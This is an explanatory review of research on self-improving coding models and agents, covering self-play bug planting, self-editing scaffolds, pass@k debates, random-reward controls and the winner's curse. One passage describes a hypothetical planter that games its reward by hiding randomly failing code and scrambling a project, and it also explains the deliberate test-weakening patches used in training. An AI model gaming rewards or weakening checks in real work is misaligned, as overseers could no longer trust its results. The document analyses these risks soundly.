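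In coding, the 3-, 7- and 14-billion-parameter coder models gained 3.7, 5.0 and 3.6 points, so the gains did not rise steadily with size. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that larger models gained more, a pattern that comes from the maths scores, which rose more than the coding scores. Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.1 points in coding from self-play, while another version of it, trained on human-written maths problems, gained 5.2.

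### Planting bugs in real projects

Working with small made-up functions is very different from ordinary software development. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) applies self-play to existing software projects. One model alternates between planting bugs and repairing them. It starts with a container that holds a project and everything needed to run it, and must work out for itself how to run the tests.

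To plant a bug, the model writes a patch that breaks the code, a script that runs the relevant tests, and a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. The system then runs a series of checks:

1. The selected tests pass on the original code.
2. At least a minimum number of them fail once the bug is in place.
3. Some of the failures disappear when the system applies the test-weakening patch.
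4. Restoring any one of the changed files makes at least one failing test pass, which shows that every changed file contributes to the bug.

The repairer gets the broken project with the weakened tests. Its instructions are the test-weakening patch in reverse, so it can see which tests its repair must pass. The system deletes the project's version history so the repairer can't look up the original code, and it restores the original test files before grading. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated bug for another attempt.

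The repairer's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The planter gets −1 if its bug fails the checks and −0.8 if the repairer's attempts all succeed or all fail. Otherwise, its reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is again the share of successful attempts. The planter therefore gets 0.775 if one attempt in eight succeeds and −0.575 if seven do. Since the repairer's attempts may all fail if a bug is too hard, the planter does best with bugs that the repairer fixes about 20% of the time.

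Wei and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta's Code World Model project. Its score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro. They estimated a standard error of about 2% for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so the larger gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the model had not practised working from such descriptions during self-play.

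The self-play model also stayed ahead of a comparison model that trained in the same containers on human-written issues and tests. Wei and colleagues conclude that the self-made tasks provided a richer signal, but the experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that those tasks were graded more fairly. The self-play repairer sees the tests it must pass, whereas hidden tests for a human-written issue may require a detail that isn't in the issue, like the name get_annotation in the pyreverse task.

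#### What made the bugs useful

When the instructions were only to add bugs, the planter settled on trivial one-line changes, such as replacing `var = 0` with `var = 1`, and the repairer learned little from them. Training worked better when the instructions were to remove large pieces of code, and best when the planter sometimes undid past changes from the project's history instead.

Rewarding the planter for well-judged difficulty had much less effect. Rewarding it only for passing the checks, regardless of how often the repairer succeeded, gave almost the same result. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) reports a similar finding for Absolute Zero. Accuracy fell by 2% when they changed the proposer's reward to favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time.

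Wei and colleagues also trained a model only to repair bugs, using valid, solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs. It did worse than the model trained with full self-play. They attribute this to the fixed supply of bugs, whereas in full self-play the planter changes along with the repairer. The repair-only model also got no practice finding tests and breaking code in meaningful ways. That practice isn't enough by itself, since a model trained only to plant bugs got worse at repairing them.

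In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain why such a game could stall. A clever enough planter could insert code that fails at random 80% of the time, then scramble the project so that nobody could find that code. The planter would keep earning its ideal reward while the repairer learned nothing. A less clever planter could keep making one narrow kind of task harder, for example by lengthening the numbers in a multiplication, much like the earlier hypothetical model that trained itself on endless subtraction. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large and varied real code, and stopping self-play before the planter finds such strategies.

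### What people still supply

Absolute Zero uses no human-written exercises during training, but people made almost everything else. The Qwen models had learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and people designed Python, the three task types and the rules for a valid program. Wei and colleagues' system relies on even more human work, including the projects, their tests, their history of changes and the containers. The researchers also wrote detailed instructions for planting bugs, which mattered more than the difficulty reward.

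Wei and colleagues regard this dependence on real projects as a strength. They argue that a person who could learn only from a Python interpreter could master every detail of Python, but not the knowledge in real codebases that the rules of the language don't imply.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) train models to predict the output of programs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks, but the programs are AI-written solutions to human contest problems. A model trained this way can estimate which of its own candidate programs will pass a problem's public tests. Using these estimates to choose between candidates improved correctness by up to 5.5 points, slightly less than running the candidates did.

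### New abilities or greater reliability

A higher score after RLVR can mean that the model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it now usually solves problems it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each task in a benchmark on a single attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60% of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 54%. But its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 60%, because it never solves the other 40% of tasks, which the old version almost always solved within 256 attempts.

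In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Models trained with RLVR did better than their starting models when both had one or a few attempts, but worse when both had tens or hundreds. In one maths experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

The curves for coding looked much the same. Yue and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 contest problems with its starting model on three benchmarks, and did the same for a 14-billion-parameter model on LiveCodeBench. The starting models could solve nearly all the coding problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach. By contrast, a model trained on a stronger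 model's worked solutions did better than its starting model at every k, though the researchers tested this only in maths.

They consider coding especially reliable evidence because a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck, but that depends on the tests. If each wrong program has a 1% chance of passing, a model that never writes a correct one will still appear to solve the task 92% of the time when given 256 attempts. False passes could therefore inflate the starting model's results at large k, particularly if its wrong answers are more varied than the trained model's.

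Chae and colleagues repeated the comparison for Absolute Zero with two coder models. After self-play, the models did better than the starting models at small k and worse at large k, though the difference at large k was not statistically significant. The paper also gives a formal argument that self-play can't produce solutions to which the starting model assigns zero probability. This limit matters little in practice, because a language model normally gives almost any text some tiny probability. It is more useful to ask which solutions a model finds in a realistic number of attempts.

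#### Replies from 2026

A falling pass@k does not prove that the model learned nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of success per attempt is probably around 1/8. Its pass@256 on that problem is then already almost exactly 1, so further training on the problem can barely raise it. That training also concentrates the model on the approaches it already uses most, which can make it stop solving other problems.

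In their maths experiment, between the 5th and 20th passes through the data, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The GRPO formula above would give each of those failed attempts an advantage of zero, but their simpler version gives each a reward of −1, so training can make wrong answers less likely even when every attempt fails.

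The newly solvable problems are weaker evidence than they seem. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the model could probably already solve some of the "unsolvable" problems before training, but only rarely. The experiment that trained only on failures is more convincing because it compares scores over whole benchmarks.

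The two sides may also be describing the same process. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can bring new problems within reach, because a long solution fails if any step fails. For instance, a model that can already do every step of a 20-step problem, but gets each one right only 60% of the time, will solve the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will solve it in about 36% of attempts.

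Studies of the models' internals haven't settled whether RLVR produces new reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that make no measurable contribution to reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end, and presents them as new reasoning behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes which answers the model gives but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally. Both studies concern maths rather than coding, and they measure different things, so both could be right.

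For code, the evidence so far mostly supports the view that RLVR makes a model more reliable. Cao and He tested the Qwen model without further training, but ran all of its candidate programs and gave it extra rounds to revise them. It averaged 44.3%, close to the RLVR-trained model's 44.9%. The model could evidently already produce many of the right programs, but needed test results to find them. *LUMOS* (2026) reports that RLVR has no consistent advantage over supervised fine-tuning on two coding benchmarks, although Cao and He found RLVR nearly five points better on average.

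Greater reliability is a real improvement for someone who asks for one program, but it isn't enough to show that self-improvement can continue. A training loop that only makes solutions the model can already produce more likely will eventually stop improving the model, unless the greater reliability brings harder tasks within reach.

### When random rewards also work

A rise in scores after training on test results doesn't prove that the test results caused it. The simplest control is to run the same training with rewards that carry no information, as Shao and colleagues did in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, reports that correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, by 29.1 points, while random rewards raised it by 21.4. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) notes that even incorrect rewards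 produced substantial gains.

This shouldn't happen, on the face of it. If a coin flip decides each reward, a right answer is as likely to get a push up as a push down. *Checking the Checkers* sets out three competing explanations:

- Clipping may strengthen habits that the model already has. For this Qwen model, the helpful habit was reasoning in the style of code.
- The model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
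- Strong models may simply tolerate bad rewards better. Researchers who favour this explanation calculate that clipping has too small an effect, and report gains in models outside the Qwen family.

The effect isn't universal. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on a newer maths competition. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports experiments where random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm. The model itself matters, since *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when two versions of the same OLMo-2 model trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, one gained more on average than the other.

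These results concern maths, so they don't show that random rewards would improve coding. But they show how misleading a before-and-after comparison can be. In the Qwen experiment, a reader relying on one would have attributed the whole 29.1-point gain to correct grading, although random grading produced nearly three quarters of that gain. Absolute Zero's main results come from other models in the Qwen2.5 family, so a random-reward control would be especially useful there.

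Some coding experiments have partial controls. Haluptzok and colleagues compared checked and unchecked solutions, which isolated the effect of checking, at least for data from Codex. In Wei and colleagues' study, the model that trained only on planting bugs got worse, so reinforcement learning in those containers doesn't automatically raise the score. Neither experiment shows what would have happened if the repairer's rewards had been random.

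### A gain with several causes

Mishra and colleagues' project shows how many other things can change between two versions. They trained GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on C++ exercises. On 26 C++ tasks, the share it solved before seeing any test feedback rose from 1.9% to 45.2%.

Mishra and colleagues qualify this result in several ways. Six of the 26 tasks were also in the training set. The final figure comes from the best four evaluation trials. The original model received the original prompts, while the final model also received information about interfaces and compilation that the researchers had derived from the tests.

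Reinforcement learning also came late in the process. A version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 36.5%, using the same improved prompts as the final model. The final model scored 2.25 tasks higher, out of 26. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, at roughly 6 to 13.5 tasks for the earlier version and 8 to 15.5 for the final model.

Results improved on some tasks and worsened on others. After reinforcement learning that ended with practice on the phone-number exercise, the model solved that exercise in all four trials, up from one. Over the same period, its successes on Gigasecond, a date calculation, fell from three to none.

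## Agents that rewrite their own program and keep what scores higher

An agent can also improve without any further training of its model, because its scaffold is ordinary code and a coding agent can edit code. Most systems of this kind repeat five steps:

1. The agent reads the logs of benchmark tasks that it failed.
2. It proposes a change to its own scaffold, such as a better tool for editing files.
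3. It makes the change in a copy of its own code.
4. The system runs the new agent on benchmark tasks and scores it by the share it solves.
5. The system stores the new agent or discards it.

Test suites still grade each patch, but the grades now add up to one score for the whole agent. A higher score supports the claim that the new agent codes better. Researchers who call the process recursive usually also claim that the new agent is better at making the next change to its program, an ability the loop doesn't measure directly.

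### Two early systems

STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer of Zelikman and colleagues, starts with a program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then runs that program on its own code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) note in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* that STOP worked only on algorithmic tasks, such as finding true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and couldn't take on general software work.

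Zelikman and colleagues did test the improver itself, by giving the original and self-improved versions the same tasks and starting programs. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) report in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* that the self-improved version did better when the underlying model was GPT-4, but not when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral.

Robeyns and colleagues built a full coding agent, SICA, that can edit its entire codebase. The best agent so far makes each new edit, where "best" means the highest utility:

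U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s).

Utility takes into account cost up to $10 per problem and time up to 300 seconds, and an attempt that times out keeps only half its utility. Suppose one agent scores 50% at $2 and 120 seconds per problem, and another scores 40% at $1 and 60 seconds. If neither times out, their utilities are 0.60 and 0.625, so the agent that solves fewer tasks makes the next edit.

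Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose unevenly from 17% to a high of 53%. The score reached 38% in round 4, fell to 27% by round 8, rose to 47%, fell to 27% again in round 13 and reached 53% in round 14. The last agent scored 51%.

The starting score was low partly because each attempt was limited to five minutes and the first agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it. Robeyns and colleagues say that much of the early gain came from faster editing and lower cost, which usually affect SWE-bench scores less. In a separate run on hard maths and science questions, the scaffold changes helped very little. The agent often passed the question to a sub-agent running o3-mini, a reasoning model that already did well alone.

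The agent had more trouble coming up with good ideas than writing the code. Robeyns and colleagues report that it struggled to propose changes that were both new and feasible, and that a poor early idea tended to lead to more like it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Goedel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber proposed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a benchmark score. They developed their system at about the same time as SICA. The main difference is that SICA's best agent makes every edit, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps many agents that can make edits.

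The search starts with one simple agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the thinking whenever an agent edits itself. Each of 80 rounds produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, the collection of agents kept so far. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
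2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements the feature in its own code.
3. On SWE-bench Verified, the new agent first attempts 10 tasks, mainly to show that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
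4. The new agent joins the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The requirement for keeping an agent is therefore very loose. A low score makes an agent less likely to become a parent but doesn't remove it. In the SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their own parents. A rule that kept only improvements would have discarded both.

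The best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, comparable to the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. The agents made sensible changes that let them view particular lines of a file, replace particular strings, make several attempts at a task, and have a second model pick the best attempt. Making several attempts takes more computation than making one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

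The search used a 50-task subset of Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, and the score on that subset rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first agent and the best agent on the full benchmark, where they scored 14.2% and 30.7%, a gain of 16.5 points compared with 24 on the subset.

Even that comparison includes the 50 tasks that guided the search. The full benchmark has 225 tasks, of which the two agents solved 32 and 69. If they did as well on the 50 tasks as before, they solved 25 and 50 of the other 175, or 14% and 29%. Doubling the score on unused tasks is a substantial improvement, but much smaller than the improvement on the subset. Zhang and colleagues did not report a similar full run for SWE-bench, so the 50.0% comes from tasks that the search used.

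#### Two ablations

An ablation removes one part of a system to find out what it contributes. Zhang and colleagues ran two.

In the first, the original agent made every edit, while the agents it edited continued to evolve. Scores rose early, then levelled off below those of the full system. This is evidence that the archive and the original editor could not have produced the whole gain alone.

The second ablation removed the archive, so the system always edited the latest version that could still edit code, good or bad. One bad change then made every later improvement harder, and this system also did worse. The result shows that an agent can't simply keep editing itself and expect to improve. But SICA also keeps an archive and picks the best agent from it, so this ablation doesn't show that the Darwin machine's wider search beats SICA's rule.

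#### Transfer to other models, benchmarks and languages

Zhang and colleagues also moved the best agents to settings that the search had not used.

The researchers kept the scaffold evolved in the SWE-bench run and changed the model inside it. On 200 tasks, o3-mini scored 23.0% in the original scaffold and 33.0% in the evolved one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 19.0% to 59.5%. The evolved scaffold therefore doesn't depend on the quirks of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This test can't show whether the scaffold depends on the tasks, because the benchmark stayed the same.

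The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This was double the starting agent's score, a gain that is unlikely to come from features that help only with particular SWE-bench tasks. Transfer in the other direction was weak. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent, so much of what the Polyglot run discovered seems to have been of little use for repairing large projects.

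An agent evolved only on Polyglot's Python tasks did about as well in the other languages as one evolved on tasks in every language, so the improvements are unlikely to be mostly tricks specific to Python.

All of these tests measure how well the agents solve coding tasks. They support the claim that the evolved agents are better at coding, but they don't measure how well those agents edit themselves.

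#### The key assumption

Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks should also be better at improving itself, because editing a scaffold is a coding task.

The argument is reasonable for writing the code, but a self-improving agent must also decide what problem to solve, which a SWE-bench task describes for it. The agent must work out from its logs which weakness matters most and think of a change that will help on tasks it hasn't seen. SICA had trouble with this part. The Darwin machine also keeps the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed, so no agent can improve them, however well it codes.

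### Judging an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. After each search, they found the highest score among each agent's descendants in the resulting family tree. They then calculated how closely the number used to choose parents had tracked that highest score.

The correlation was 0.285 on SWE-bench and 0.383 on Polyglot for the Darwin machine, and 0.444 and 0.274 for SICA. Agents that code better tend to have better descendants, but correlations of this size account for only about 8% to 20% of the variation. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because both measures come from small sets of tasks, and chance errors in either one weaken a correlation.

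Wang and colleagues' alternative is to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. What they would like to know is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will eventually contain. They prove that exact knowledge of this quantity would be enough to make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under simplifying assumptions such as that proofs cost nothing. In practice they estimate it from the results so far:

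estimate for agent a = passes in a's clade / (passes + fails in a's clade).

Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 tasks and its two children solve 3 of 10 each. Agent B solves 4 of 10, but its children solve 6 and 8. Counting each agent's results together with its children's, A's estimate is 12/30, or 40%, and B's is 18/30, or 60%. SICA's rule would rank A higher if speed and cost were equal, while the Huxley machine would rank B higher.

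The choice is also partly random. For each agent, the system draws a random number from a distribution based on its clade's passes and fails, and the agent with the highest number makes the next edit. Clades with few results have wide distributions, so their agents sometimes get the highest number. The distributions narrow as the budget runs out.

The Huxley machine also runs one agent on one task at a time, instead of giving every new agent a fixed batch of tests. It creates a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents, which allows about 16 agents after 100 tests and about 55 after 800. If an agent fails its first nine tasks, the machine can test a more promising one instead.

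Wang and colleagues found that the clade estimate correlated with descendants' later success at 0.778 on SWE-bench and 0.626 on Polyglot. They removed the most successful branch from each estimate so that the branch's success wasn't used to predict itself, and they gave more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the SWE-bench correlation was 0.512, not far above SICA's 0.444.

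They then gave all three systems the same starting agent and up to 800 tests:

| | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | Polyglot subset | CPU-hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the final agents solved 30, 32 and 34 of the 60 tasks, and SICA's run had repeated errors after 360 tests. Differences of two tasks are weak evidence that one way of choosing parents is better than another. The saving in computer time is much larger, but some of it comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which does not depend on clades.

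A longer run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 tests. With GPT-5 mini as the model, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, excluding the 93 tasks that are also in Verified. On the remaining 207, it scored 40.1% (about 83 tasks), compared with 34.8% (72) for its starting agent and 39.6% (82) for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, with the same model. The final agent therefore gained about 5 points on unseen tasks, compared with 8 on the tasks used in the run, and roughly matched SWE-agent.

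#### Comparing failures before editing

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the Huxley machine's search but changed what an agent reads before editing itself. The agent may get logs of two different tasks, instead of the log of one failed task, to help it find a recurring weakness. It may also get another agent's log of the same task, to see what that agent did differently.

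The Huxley machine and the Mendel machine both used a small Qwen model, the same starting agents, 200 tests and 24 edits. On 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% with the Huxley machine and to 78.3% with the Mendel machine. On Polyglot, it rose from 50.8% to 77.9% with Huxley and to 93.2% with Mendel.

What happened next is more informative. Liu and colleagues froze the agents evolved on Polyglot and ran them on subsets of two other benchmarks:

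| | Polyglot (used in the search) | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% | 16.7% | 41.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 77.9% | 13.3% | 43.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | 93.2% | 26.7% | 55.0% |

The Mendel agent gained 42 points on Polyglot but only 10 and 13 points on two other benchmarks. The Huxley agent gained 27 points on Polyglot and essentially nothing on the other two. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the Huxley machine's gain on SWE-bench Verified mostly carried over to the related SWE-bench Lite, so how much of a gain carries over seems to depend heavily on how similar the benchmarks are.

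The comparisons between logs may not have caused the Mendel machine's lead. With comparisons between tasks but not between agents, the machine scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley machine, which makes neither kind. Comparing tasks may help only when combined with comparing agents, but ordinary variation between runs is at least as likely an explanation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of these experiments limited the number of independent runs.

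### An agent that does AI research

The systems above use skill at fixing software as a stand-in for skill at improving agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to improving agents. Its agent receives a working program and a way to score it, then tries to raise the score by editing the program. The tasks include training machine learning models, designing algorithms for puzzles with vast numbers of possible answers, and improving other agents' scaffolds.

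The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on each task until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It sees a public score for every program it tries, then submits one. The system scores that program on private data the agent never sees, and the agent's grade is the average of these private scores over all tasks. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and rewrites the best one. The rewritten agent replaces the current one only if it gets a higher grade.

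The fixed budget stops an agent from raising its grade just by spending more, which may explain part of the Darwin machine's gain. The private data also stop it from raising its grade by fitting its programs closely to the public scores.

An eight-day run tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, the last of them at step 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a research agent that Weco AI had developed by hand over two years. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. Because the grades decided which agents survived, Srikanth and colleagues don't treat their rise as proof of general improvement. They ran the starting agent, the best agent from step 47 and the final agent on four benchmarks that had not been used in the search.

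Both evolved agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, and the final agent equalled or beat the handmade one. Three of the benchmarks contained new tasks of familiar kinds. The fourth, WeatherBench 2, required the agent to improve the core of a physics-based weather forecasting program, a task unlike any used for selection. Each evolved agent found the same type of numerical improvement in all three attempts. The starting agent and the handmade agent each found something comparable at most once.

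That is good evidence of transfer to a new field, though it comes from a single forecasting task. More steps didn't always help. The step-47 agent had a lower grade than the final agent but did better on WeatherBench 2 and on MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions.

The most important changes were to how the agent searches and what it remembers. The starting agent always built on its best program so far, and its prompts contained the full history of its attempts. The final agent switches between five strategies and reads a short summary instead, which made a typical prompt about 7 times shorter on one benchmark and up to about 50 times shorter on others. Some of the new code did nothing. For example, one rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky score, but it could never change the order of the candidates. A gate that scores the whole agent doesn't show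 which parts of a rewrite raised the score.

In this run, the handmade agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, made every edit, so the evolved agents did not edit themselves, despite the paper's title. The agents it edited ran on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. The run resembles the Darwin machine's first ablation, which also used one fixed editor, but this run kept producing improvements for much longer, probably because its editor was far more capable. Its seven improvements therefore don't show whether the evolved agents were becoming better editors.

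### Evidence that the improver itself got better

Chen and colleagues separate claims about the final system from claims about the process that produced it. They collected 114 studies from an online archive of research papers by searching for the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and close variants. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving. The audit sets out what each claim needs and counts how many of those 90 studies report the key test:

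| Claim | Key test | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in choosing versions | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up from round to round | Separate checks of successive versions | 27 of the 45 that claim it |
| The loop works repeatedly | At least two complete runs, each with a separate check | 20 of 90 |
| The later improver is better | Earlier and later improvers working from the same start with the same budget | 4 of the 26 that claim it |
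| The improver's gains keep growing | A series of such comparisons | not counted |

The fourth test is necessary because the improver and the system it improves usually change together. Let g(s, I) be the average gain when improver I edits system s on a fixed budget. To show that a later improver is better than an earlier one, a researcher has to find that

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

for the same s. When agents edit themselves, the early improver works only on the early system and the late improver only on the late one. Chen and colleagues give an example with two systems that both score zero. Any improver can raise the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.8. If the early improver happens to work on the first system and the late improver on the second, the late one seems far better, although the two are equally good. The opposite can happen too. An improver may get better while its gains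 shrink because the system has little left to gain.

A swap test compares two improvers by giving both the same system to work on. For the Darwin machine, the original agent and the final agent would each edit the original agent's code on the same budget, and separate tasks would show whose version was better. The machine's first ablation instead compared a whole run with an evolving editor to a whole run with a fixed one. After the first few edits, the two editors were working on different agents. The ablation supports the claim that letting the editor change helps over a run, but it doesn't establish that the final agent is a better editor than the first.

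Clade scores have the same limitation. An agent's descendants inherit its code, so they may score well because that code was a good starting point, even if the agent is bad at editing code.

Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 report some related comparison, and almost all of those comparisons favour the new system. Only four studies used a swap test with matched budgets. One was STOP, whose result was mixed. MetaRSI applied its original and updated improvers to separate copies of the same system, which gained 4.9 and 7.2 points respectively. The later improver also did better in a study of Sivia, a skill-updating system. It did better in MASS too, but there the same model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. The gains in MASS were measured by language-model judges, and its results on two benchmarks with executable tests were flat.

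These counts describe what researchers reported, and some are probably too high. An AI assistant did most of the first reading. In a random sample that a person checked independently, 45% of self-described recursive studies used separate tasks, compared with 60% in the full count, and 14% had repeated, separately checked runs, compared with 22%. The count of swap tests is more reliable because an independent coder assessed all the improver comparisons. The search could still have missed relevant work that doesn't use the phrase. Chen and colleagues also examined 20 well-known studies, mostly from outside their search. Of the eight that claimed a better improver, only STOP had run a swap test.

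Srikanth and colleagues ran a test of this kind after their main experiment. They had the step-47 agent edit its own code in three 50-step runs, and had the handmade agent edit the same code in another three. The step-47 agent got close to its final level after about 20 steps and the handmade agent after about 40, but their average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because the final grades varied from run to run and the additional runs needed to settle the question would have cost too much.

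## Telling a real gain from noise and selection

Variation between runs left Srikanth and colleagues' comparison of two editors inconclusive, and it also affects claim 2, that a new version solves more coding tasks than the old one. The comparison between versions can be wrong even if the same patch would pass or fail every time it was tested. This is because a model usually writes a different patch on each attempt, and because a benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks people care about. An equally typical sample would give different scores.

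### How far a score can be off

If a version has a true pass rate p and attempts n independent tasks, the standard error of its score (the typical distance between the score and p) is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a true pass rate of 50%, this gives:

| Tasks | Standard error | Range of about 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 19% to 81% |
| 60 | 6.5 points | 37% to 63% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |
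| 500 | 2.2 points | 46% to 54% |

A difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone. If two versions with a true success rate of 50% attempt separate sets of 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is 5 points. On SICA's 50 tasks, the standard error would be about 10 points, so the fall from 38% to 27% in its early rounds could easily be noise.

It is better to give both versions the same tasks and compare the results task by task. Suppose the old version solves 100 of 200 tasks and the new one solves 112. The new version solves 30 tasks that the old one failed, and fails 18 that the old one solved. The other 152 tasks don't favour either version, because the results match. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 48 tasks with different results would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin flip. The probability that at least 30 of them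 would favour the new version is then about 0.06. Statisticians call this calculation an exact sign test, or McNemar's test.

The 6-point rise just misses the usual threshold for significance, a probability below 0.05. If one of the 18 losses had been a gain, the probability would be 0.03 and the rise would count as significant. Reporting the size of the gain with its uncertainty is more useful. Here the gain is 6 points with a standard error of 3.4, which is compatible with values from slightly below zero to nearly 13 points.

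Larger gains pass this kind of check. The Darwin machine's first agent solved roughly 25 of the 175 Polyglot tasks that its search didn't use, and its best agent solved roughly 50. That difference is more than three standard errors, even without pairing the results by task.

### The winner's curse

These calculations assume that someone picked the two versions before seeing any scores. A self-improvement loop instead makes many versions and keeps one that scored well.

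Suppose a loop creates 80 agents that are all as good as the original, with a true pass rate of 50%, and scores each on 60 tasks. Each score has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points. The highest of 80 independent draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.4 standard errors above the average, so the best agent would score around 66% and appear to have improved by 16 points when it hasn't improved at all. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

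The example is idealised, and the illusory gain in a real loop is smaller than 16 points. Real loops usually give every agent the same tasks, so some of the luck is shared and can't favour one agent. Some agents fail early and never reach 60 tasks. Agents also differ in quality, so the leader is normally ahead partly on merit.

Retesting the leaders also helps. The Darwin machine gives its top agents another 140 tasks. The lucky leader in the example would solve about half of those, lowering its score on all 200 tasks to about 55% and the false gain to about 5 points. Counting only the 140 new tasks would remove the false gain, unless the loop used those results to choose among several leaders.

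#### Measurements in complete loops

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect by having Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the loop gives the model its current instruction and four of its mistakes, and the model writes up to four new instructions. The loop scores these on a selection set and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule known as greedy acceptance. The selection set stays the same for all 20 rounds. Hu and Tang also scored the results on 600 held-out items.

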